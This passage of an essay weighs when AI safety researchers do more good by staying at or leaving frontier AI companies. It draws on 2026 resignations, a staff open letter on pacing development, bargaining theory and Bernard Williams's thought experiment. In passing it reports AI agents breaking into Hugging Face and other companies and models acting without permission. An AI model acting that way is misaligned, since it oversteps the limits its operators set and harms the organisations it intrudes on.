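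Coxon is an imperfect comparison for Shlegeris's ten. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so Anthropic lost no safety work when he quit. If one of the ten quit in the same way, the team would lose a tenth of its work, and the publicity would have to make up for that.

### David Robinson

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October, knew more about how the company handled safety. During his three and a half years there, he helped draft its preparedness framework, the policy that sets out which dangers it tests for and how it responds. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its leading models.

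Robinson concluded that the main problem was OpenAI's culture. In an essay for The Atlantic, he described people who had succeeded through extreme confidence and so started with "unimpeded optimism" that they could solve problems as they arose. OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. Robinson thought this had become too dangerous and that AI needed precautions more like those in aviation and nuclear power.

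Mint reports that he considered two changes urgent. He wanted AI companies to make more use of safety expertise from other fields, and he wanted researchers to develop a new science that could show whether a model would behave safely when nobody was watching, before anyone built significantly more capable systems. A company could make the first change by hiring some engineers from an airline, but the second would require it to stop building significantly more capable systems until the science was ready, which might take years.

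OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. A spokesperson told The Indian Express that the company pauses training or holds back models "when we need to slow down". It had done both in the previous few months. This doesn't fully answer Robinson, who objected to a company having to get into trouble before it learns that it needs to slow down. The measures also seem to have been under way already, so they aren't good evidence that his resignation changed anything.

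He opened his essay by admitting that resigning from an AI company had become "something of a cliché". This may help explain why a senior insider with a specific criticism drew less attention than Coxon had the month before. Mint reports that OpenAI had also recently lost its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, and dismissed three safety researchers. Each further departure strengthens the case that something is wrong, but attracts less attention because it is less surprising than the one before.

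### The staff who signed and stayed

Employees of leading AI companies had tried a different approach that summer. In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, 1,134 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. More than 1,300 people had signed by early September.

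*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. These might include ways for one country to check that another isn't secretly training a more powerful model.

The signatories had unusual support from their employers. Dario Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

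The signatories' request is a poor test of what employees can achieve against their leaders' wishes. They asked Washington to act and accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone, so a chief executive could endorse all of it without changing any of the company's plans.

The endorsement may still have been useful. An employee who has seen the chief executive sign has less reason to fear raising the subject at work, and can later ask why the company isn't acting on its words. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, called the open letter the most important in years. He was encouraged partly by the effect he expected it to have and partly by learning that so many people would sign.

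Employees of rival companies can also use a joint letter to show each other where they stand, as hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees did when they urged limits on military AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, they accused the US government of trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in, which would work "only if none of us know where the others stand". People at other companies learn much less from one person's resignation about what their own colleagues would support.

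Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the concerns behind the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had acted without permission, which would have been reason enough to pause without the letter. The letter may have made OpenAI's leaders more cautious, but on 28 August the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model.

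Staff and outsiders can sometimes win a concession without a resignation or the leaders' approval. Later in 2026, Wiblin criticized Anthropic for privately promoting a draft federal law under which only the US commerce secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and any order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. After an outcry online, Amodei admitted that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about the states. Wiblin thought the changes were too small because states still couldn't halt a model, and he urged Anthropic's employees to keep up the pressure.

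In that dispute, as in the one over OpenAI's exit agreements, critics could quote particular clauses from a document, and the company could rewrite the document without slowing its research. Robinson's complaint was about culture, so critics had no such text to quote, and OpenAI would have had to give up far more to adopt his remedy.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment.

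Amodei also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". This was a strong statement, because his company was already using its models to help build their successors. However, only the commitment to evaluators was firm. The other two steps depended on competitors and governments, so Anthropic could fail to take them without breaking its word.

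Anthropic seems to have gone further than the firm commitment. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there, left around the same time as Coxon but waited until November to publish an explanation. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits the company with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large pretraining run, and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. This praise is more convincing because the letter is mostly critical, and Zarkesh no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

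The criticism is also relevant to pacing. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's case for staying ahead depends on distrusting its competitors, so trusting them more would make the company's own work harder to defend. However sincere its leaders are, Anthropic could therefore find it hard to accept any agreement that weakened its position. Zarkesh recognized the full extent of this bias only after leaving and talking to people at other companies.

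Zarkesh sees more hope in OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text. Companies normally guard these figures because the losses show how fast pretraining is improving. Rivals that shared them could agree on a maximum rate of progress and check whether everyone was keeping to it. But the figures are weak evidence of how much harm a model could do, and OpenAI may prefer this measure because it serves the company's interests.

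### Which event deserves the credit

The events of that summer came so close together that nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| August | OpenAI pauses some of its training |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and Altman promises to match the commitment on evaluators |
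| Late September | The US and China begin a dialogue on AI, and six companies sign the White House accord |

Amodei had already wanted a slower pace for months, so Coxon can't have given him the idea. In January he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI was advancing too fast and called for regulation to slow the leading companies. In June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He also signed the July statement. The attention Coxon drew may still have persuaded him to publish sooner or to promise more.

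When Understanding AI assessed the effects of Coxon's post, Trump was already due to meet Chinese officials, with AI safety on the agenda. The resignation may have made talks more attractive to both governments, but they also had other reasons to hold them.

The events also influenced one another. Coxon mentioned the summer's incidents when he explained why he was worried, so some of his effect was due to the Hugging Face breach. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention surged after his post and that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown increased it further. So some of the attention that people credit to Coxon came from Amodei and Altman.

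Comparing Coxon with Sharma gives a rough idea of how much timing mattered. Both left Anthropic in 2026 with a warning about the fate of the world. Sharma had worked there longer and in a more relevant job, but Coxon's warning had far more effect on the public. By September, AI agents had broken into real companies, and more than a thousand employees had asked for a way to slow down. But Coxon also wrote more plainly, and senior colleagues backed him in public, so timing doesn't explain the whole difference.

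An accident and a resignation may achieve much more together than either would alone. The invented numbers below illustrate this with the chance that a leading company promises to bring in outside evaluators.

| | Nobody resigns publicly | Somebody resigns publicly |
|---|---|---|
| No serious accident | 10% | 15% |
| A serious accident | 40% | 70% |

A resignation raises the chance by 30 points after an accident, from 40% to 70%, but would raise it by only five points, from 10% to 15%, in a year without one. An accident raises the chance by 55 points if someone has resigned, from 15% to 70%. Giving each event full credit and adding the results would be a mistake, because the total would be 85 points, while the two events together raise the chance by only 60.

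Dated drafts of Amodei's essay would help settle how much Coxon's resignation mattered. If an August draft already included the commitment to evaluators, the resignation could have changed little except when Anthropic announced the commitment. If the commitment first appeared on 10 September, Coxon probably deserves much of the credit.

### When staff leave an unconcerned developer

Wiblin gives two explanations for why AI companies listen to their staff: conscience and the fear of losing talent. Both apply less well to a developer that does not share its safety staff's concern. Its leaders would fear losing talent only if the engineers they wanted to hire cared about catastrophic risk or disliked working for a company with a bad reputation.

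The company's simplest response to resignations would be to do nothing. If all ten safety staff resigned, it would lose none of the work its leaders valued most, and the leaders might even be relieved. They could leave the jobs empty, or fill them with people content to work on less serious problems, such as chatbots that swear.

A more careful company might try to make the next departure quieter. It could pay people to stay until after an important launch, or spread their equity over more years so that leaving early cost more. Bringing back a clause like OpenAI's would be riskier now that journalists know to look for one. The company could also tell its safety staff less, so that anyone who left would have little to reveal, but that would make the work harder for those who stayed.

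The company could also say publicly that the person had misunderstood the work, broken a rule or wanted attention. Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon and kept their jobs, at least at first. Colleagues at a less tolerant company might stay silent, and the public would then have to choose between one former employee's account and the company's denial.

The company might also make a token concession, such as publishing a safety policy it did not intend to follow if doing so would delay a launch. If outsiders took the policy seriously, the resignation would have made the company look safer.

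A resignation could still change outcomes by influencing people the company doesn't control. Coxon could warn that the builders of AI were privately afraid of it. Someone leaving an unconcerned developer might instead report, perhaps more alarmingly, that its leaders weren't afraid and had taken hardly any precautions. A legislator could use that to argue for a law, a customer could ask for an independent test, and a competitor considering slowing down might decide that doing so was too risky.

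## When leaving does more good than staying

A safety employee who is thinking of quitting has to weigh the net effect of staying against that of leaving. If they stay, they may prevent some harm from inside the company, but their presence may also do harm by reassuring outsiders or speeding up development. If they leave, they can do good elsewhere, but the departure itself also has an effect, which can be negative if, for example, the company reacts by hiring fewer people like them.

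The good and the harm of staying both depend on who, if anybody, would take over the job. If the company would boast about a successor's work just as it boasted about the first person's, quitting doesn't end the false reassurance.

Staying also keeps open the option of leaving later, while a person who leaves may not be able to return. That favours staying when the two options seem likely to do about the same amount of good. But the same argument will apply every year, so someone who relies on it may never leave.

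### When a threat to leave helps

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argued that economists had concentrated on exit (leaving) and political scientists on voice (complaining), so each group's account was incomplete. The two affect each other. An organisation takes a complaint more seriously when the person making it could easily leave and would be hard to replace.

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* analyses this using game theory. In the model, leaving involves a loss, and an organisation's leaders may be able to prevent the departure by choosing a different policy. Using voice to influence the policy also involves a loss, but it gives members a share of what is gained when nobody leaves.

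For example, an engineer's resignation might delay a product by six weeks, while the safeguard she wants would delay it by two. The company would save four weeks by agreeing to the safeguard, so she can bargain by threatening to resign. If her resignation wouldn't delay the product, the leaders would see the safeguard only as a loss, and her threat would add nothing to her argument.

Most of Shlegeris's ten would be in the weaker position. Their leaders keep them only because firing them would be a nuisance, and a resignation would spare leaders that trouble. Levine makes a similar point about public services in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*. He thinks at least as many officials would like people to leave as want a bigger operation, because the workload shrinks and the most troublesome people go. For example, the heads of city school systems don't suffer when some children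 move to private schools.

Levine also points out that exit conveys no information. Managers can count the people who leave, but they can't learn from the number why anyone left or what would have kept them. A threat to resign is therefore more useful when it comes with a specific request.

A safety researcher has more leverage if she also does work the leaders value, such as keeping a product's jailbreak filter working, or if engineers they value would leave with her. OpenAI's staff had this kind of leverage in autumn 2023, when the company's non-profit board dismissed Altman for alleged dishonesty. According to 80,000 Hours, he regained control after employees threatened to leave, and then replaced the board. The threat was believable because Altman had appeared willing to take the staff to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner.

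Ten safety researchers couldn't match the mass resignation threat that OpenAI's employees made. That threat didn't promote caution either, since employees used it to defeat the board that was supposed to hold OpenAI to its non-profit mission. Employees' power to leave helps safety only if the employees who have that power want more safety.

People who threaten to quit also need to be able to afford to do it. 80,000 Hours advises anyone who joins an AI company to be ready to quit, and to keep savings and sources of ideas outside the company. The advice is meant to help people leave a harmful job, but it would also give them more bargaining power while they stayed. Someone who needs the next share payment to cover a mortgage has little bargaining power, and someone who has already threatened to leave and then stayed has even less.

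### Conditions that tip the balance

A shrinking safety team is a reason to stay until its safeguards stop working, and then it may suddenly become a reason to leave. Shlegeris advises against leaving thinly staffed teams because each member matters more. But a team can become too small to do its job. If night shifts on a monitor take three people and only two are left, they may exhaust themselves running a system that fails every weekend.

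It is easier to see whether the company adopts the team's proposals. The best measure is the number of proposals still in use, because a developer that does not share the team's concern can agree to a proposal and never implement it.

One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* argued that people who quit had inside information about whether safety work was succeeding, so their leaving should make others more doubtful that it can succeed. The commenter added that the stated reason may be false, because quitting over safety sounds better than quitting over poor performance. A newcomer could learn more by asking several former employees which of their safeguards remained in place.

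Freedom to publish matters because others can use the work even when the employer ignores it. Resigning gives researchers less of this freedom than they might expect, because confidentiality agreements still cover what they learned at work. They can start new research and argue in general terms, but they usually can't take their old results with them.

Safety staff who leave have more outside jobs to choose from than they used to. 80,000 Hours lists government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, policy research groups such as RAND and GovAI, non-profits such as METR and Redwood, and university research groups. It also lists companies that build AI products without trying to develop more powerful systems. Government bodies can't match AI companies' pay, so they have more trouble recruiting, which may make each good recruit more valuable.

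According to 80,000 Hours, governments and independent evaluators may worry about hiring someone from an AI company, especially if the person still has a financial stake in it. Someone who hopes to move to an evaluator should find out early whether they can sell or give up their shares.

The access a person loses by leaving varies between companies. OpenAI now lets outside assessors see unfinished models and talk to staff, so a researcher who moved to one of those organisations might keep some of the access that made the inside job useful. If a company admits no outside assessors, its last safety employee may be the only person who both understands the danger and can see the system.

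### Who would take the job instead

80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that taking a harmful job is acceptable because somebody else would do it anyway. Its reasons are that the person hired would probably do the harmful work better than the runner-up, and that companies short of talent get more done with each recruit.

80,000 Hours also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important consideration. One difficulty is that hiring a replacement can leave a vacancy elsewhere. When an engineer leaves an AI company, the company may hire her successor from a non-profit, which then hires a university researcher, whose post stays empty. If there are ten safety jobs and only nine suitable people, one job will be empty whatever the engineer does. Her decision affects which job that is, perhaps through a chain of moves she never hears about.

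If the work is useful, the best applicant has reason to take the job because they would probably do more good than the runner-up. A shortage of qualified applicants is another reason, since the post might otherwise stay empty. But a developer unconcerned about safety may prefer whoever is least likely to object, so its job offer is weaker evidence that the next candidate would have done worse.

Another defence is that one person adds little to such a large field. An expert quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that around 6,000 authors attended the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, so one more would add only a six-thousandth. The expert thought someone worried about AI risk might gain skills and influence that later did more good than their work on capabilities did harm.

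The fraction is a poor measure of harm because it counts every author equally. Someone who joins the team training a company's largest model is one of a much smaller group doing more consequential work. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions. It generally recommends building skills elsewhere, though it doesn't say the argument is never right.

### George and the keener chemist

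In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams published a case that resembles some of these decisions, retold in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. His wife's job puts a strain on the family that is harming the children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man says that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without such scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

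Under utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, George should clearly accept the job. His family will be better off and the weapons will probably advance more slowly.

Williams thought a utilitarian who disliked that answer couldn't change it by counting George's guilt or the bad example he would set. If taking the job is best, George has done nothing wrong by utilitarian standards, so his guilt is irrational and shouldn't count for much. And his decision isn't public enough to set an example. That last point applies less to a well-known safety researcher, because other people may copy her.

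Williams objected that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does. He connected this idea with integrity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that by integrity he meant something closer to wholeness than to honesty. A person with integrity acts from the projects and convictions central to his life. Under utilitarianism, he must put them aside whenever other people's choices change which action would do the most good.

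Williams was criticizing what the utilitarian leaves out when deciding. He didn't claim that the story proves George should refuse, or that weapons work is forbidden whatever the consequences. He also invented Jim, who can save a group of prisoners by shooting one of them, and supposed that the utilitarian answer was right in Jim's case.

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reply that George's refusal does nothing for the people whom the keener chemist's weapons would kill. Some consequentialists, including Peter Railton and Amartya Sen, would also count the value of acting on one's own convictions among the results. Williams rejected this compromise because he thought anyone willing to weigh his deepest convictions in that way had already lost the argument.

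A researcher who takes a job making models more capable, to keep somebody more reckless out of it, is in nearly the same position as George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's thought experiment who is offered a weapons job that a keener rival will otherwise take. Even a consequentialist should hesitate over this plan. In the thought experiment, we know the rival exists, but a recruiter who says the same thing is guessing and wants to fill the post. The researcher would also have to spend years working less zealously than the rival would, without getting fired or coming to enjoy being good at the job.

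Safety staff differ from George because their work reduces risk only if they do it well. They would face his problem if the job changed, for instance if a manager asked them to sign a report they considered misleading and said a colleague would sign it if they refused. A consequentialist would ask what the colleague would put in the report, and someone concerned with integrity would also ask whether they could put their own name to it.

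Integrity can also be a reason to stay, since somebody who has built a career around preventing an AI catastrophe might betray that commitment by abandoning a safeguard that works. A sensible compromise is to list in advance a few things one won't do for the company, and to judge everything else by its consequences. Misleading a regulator belongs on the list, because people inside the company will always be able to argue that the consequences justify doing it just once.

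### What staying does to judgement

Safety staff who stay keep their access to models, colleagues and plans, but they may come to see the danger differently, for reasons they wouldn't have accepted before they joined.

An anonymous expert consulted by 80,000 Hours said that people should always assume their workplace affects them psychologically. In this expert's experience, people at companies developing AI capabilities tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and the expert guessed that much of this came from wishful thinking and a desire to fit in. Another expert imagined a person who joins OpenAI or Google DeepMind to learn, makes friends there, and comes to appreciate what AI can do. This person ends up saying the risk is overblown, without having heard any argument that would have convinced them before they joined.

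These are impressions, and there is some evidence against them. Marks, who works at Anthropic, said that senior employees there were generally the most worried. But Anthropic tends to attract worried people, so this doesn't show that someone would stay worried at a company where few colleagues were. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that colleagues can also change a person's mind with good arguments. Having a record of what one believed before starting the job helps in telling a good argument from social pressure.

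80,000 Hours recommends that employees keep friends outside the company, so that some of the people they talk to don't depend on its success for income. It also suggests that researchers might spend some of their work time with an outside safety group. The first anonymous expert would be most excited by an alignment researcher who spent time both at AI companies and away from them.

To see how this affects timing, suppose that each year there is a 20% chance of an accident that makes the leaders willing to listen, and a 10% chance that an employee stops wanting to use such an opportunity. In her first year, the chance that the accident happens and she uses it is 18% (0.2 × 0.9). If no accident has happened by the start of her fifth year, the chance for that year is about 12% (0.2 × 0.9⁵). Waiting through her fifth year is therefore worth about a third less than waiting through her first,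 even though an accident is just as likely.

A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date. Their account of how the company tests its models is most useful in the first few months, before the company replaces the models and perhaps the tests, so anyone who plans to speak publicly has a reason to do it soon. Someone who plans to build tools for the remaining team should leave while its members still know them well enough to answer their messages.

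### Leaving quietly, publicly or together

Public departures are the most memorable, but they may not be typical. Shlegeris had talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought the companies weren't cautious enough, and most hadn't directly criticized their employers afterwards. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* counted around six people who had criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk when announcing that they were leaving.

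| Way of leaving | When it helps most | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Quietly, with a specific note to colleagues | Someone still inside can act on the note | Outsiders learn nothing |
| Publicly | The person has facts they can lawfully disclose, and somebody outside can use them | The company may trust the remaining safety staff less |
| Together | The company needs the people who are going | The safeguards lose everyone who maintains them at once |

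Someone who leaves quietly may be able to return or work with the company as an assessor, and can still speak publicly later, whereas a public departure is hard to take back. Past resignations suggest that most people should expect leaving to have only a modest effect, and several years of good outside work after a quiet exit may well achieve more than a week of media interviews.

Staff who leave together can start their own company. In 2021, seven people left OpenAI after differences over safety and founded Anthropic, which they were free to run in their own way. Anthropic went on to employ many safety researchers, but it also became another competitor in building more powerful AI. Whether the departure reduced risk depends on how Anthropic's influence on safety compares with its effect on the pace of development, and even its former staff disagree about that.

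The ten safety staff Shlegeris describes probably couldn't found an AI company, and if they all left, nobody would remain to install what outsiders built. Instead, three might join an independent group and develop safeguards that need very little compute, while the other seven kept their access and told the three, through approved channels, which kinds of tool would be easiest to use. Splitting up would make sense if seven people could keep the existing safeguards running almost as well as ten.

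### An engineer and a report writer

Suppose two employees at an AI company have offers from a non-profit. One is an engineer who maintains the program that reviews what the company's AI agents did overnight. Every few weeks somebody updates the agents and the program breaks, and nobody else would repair it if she didn't. The other writes the company's safety reports. Managers thank him for his warnings, remove the most serious ones, publish the rest and launch on schedule.

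The table gives invented values for each of them, in thousandths of a percentage point of catastrophic risk removed. It assumes that nobody would take over either job.

| | Engineer | Report writer |
|---|---|---|
| What the person prevents by staying | 10 | 1 |
| Harm their presence does | 2 | 3 |
| **Value of staying** | **8** | **−2** |
| What they could do outside | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of the departure | 0 | 1 |
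| **Value of leaving** | **3** | **4** |

The engineer should stay and the writer should leave, but the engineer might do even better by training a colleague to replace her and then leaving. If the program kept 80% of its net value under the colleague, it would be worth 6.4, and the engineer's work at the non-profit would add 3. The total of 9.4 is more than the 8 she achieves by staying. The months she spends on the handover may matter more than which job she chooses.

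Her case for staying would weaken if nobody read the program's alerts, or if managers gave the agents more freedom because the program existed. Either could happen even if the program worked perfectly, so she can't rely on its technical record alone.

If the company replaced the writer with somebody who wrote more flattering reports, the successor might do 6 units of net harm. Leaving would then have a net value of −2 (4 − 6), the same as staying. The case for staying would be stronger if his uncut drafts were the only record of the danger that a board member or an outside assessor could read. After an accident, the company might use a warning that everyone had ignored to decide what to fix first.

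Before he resigns, he could ask managers to restore the missing warnings or take his name off the report, and send the full version to whoever oversees safety on the board. If the danger is serious enough, he may have legal protection for reporting it to a regulator, depending on where he works. He would learn more from a refusal at each stage than from another year of polite thanks, and he would have a specific complaint to leave behind.

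### Tests to write down before joining

Employees can more easily decide what would justify leaving before they have colleagues, a salary and unvested shares. 80,000 Hours tells employees to keep asking whether they could quit, but also lists the stress of repeatedly reassessing a role as a disadvantage of these jobs. Fixed review dates would help people keep asking with less stress, because someone who will review the decision in June doesn't have to reopen it after every bad meeting in March.

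These thresholds are examples, and a different job would need different ones.

| Date | What to check | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before signing | Rules on publishing and talking to outside researchers | The company won't put them in writing | Don't join |
| Month 3 | Share of time spent on the agreed safety work | Less than half | Ask for the original job back, and leave if nothing has changed by month 6 |
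| Every 6 months | Savings, not counting the company's shares | Less than six months' living costs | Save more before taking on any new expense |
| Month 12 | The first ten safeguards proposed | None is running | Start looking for another job and leave within six months |
| Each launch | Written replies to the team's warnings | None for two launches in a row | Take the warnings to the board, then leave if it doesn't answer within a month |
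| Every year | One's own estimate of takeover risk | It has halved, and two informed friends outside aren't convinced by the reasons | Take a month away from the company before deciding whether to stay |
| Whenever the team shrinks | Whether its main safeguards still run | They have failed for a month and nobody will be hired | Hand over what still works and leave |

The test on proposals needs a fairly large number of them. A company that adopts 30% of safety proposals, each independently of the others, would still reject all of the first six about 12% of the time, and all of the first ten about 3% of the time. The test can also miss a bad company. One that adopts just 5% of proposals would accept at least one of the first ten about 40% of the time, so passing once is no reason to stop checking. Ten trivial proposals would prove little either way, so the person should note in advance which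 ones matter.

A missed threshold is also a reason to check the facts before resigning. The former OpenAI employee who replied to *Ten people on the inside* hadn't left over weak security, but said that if they had, they would first have tried harder to find out which protections the company already had and made specific objections internally. That might take a few weeks, and it guards against resigning over a safeguard that seems to be missing but exists in another department.

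A private promise is even easier to drop than a company's published safety policy, because nobody else knows about it. A staff member who has listed tests for deciding whether to stay could give a copy to a friend outside the industry and agree to give a written reason for any change before the test date. The friend can then ask whether they passed each test, and they can answer yes or no without revealing anything confidential.
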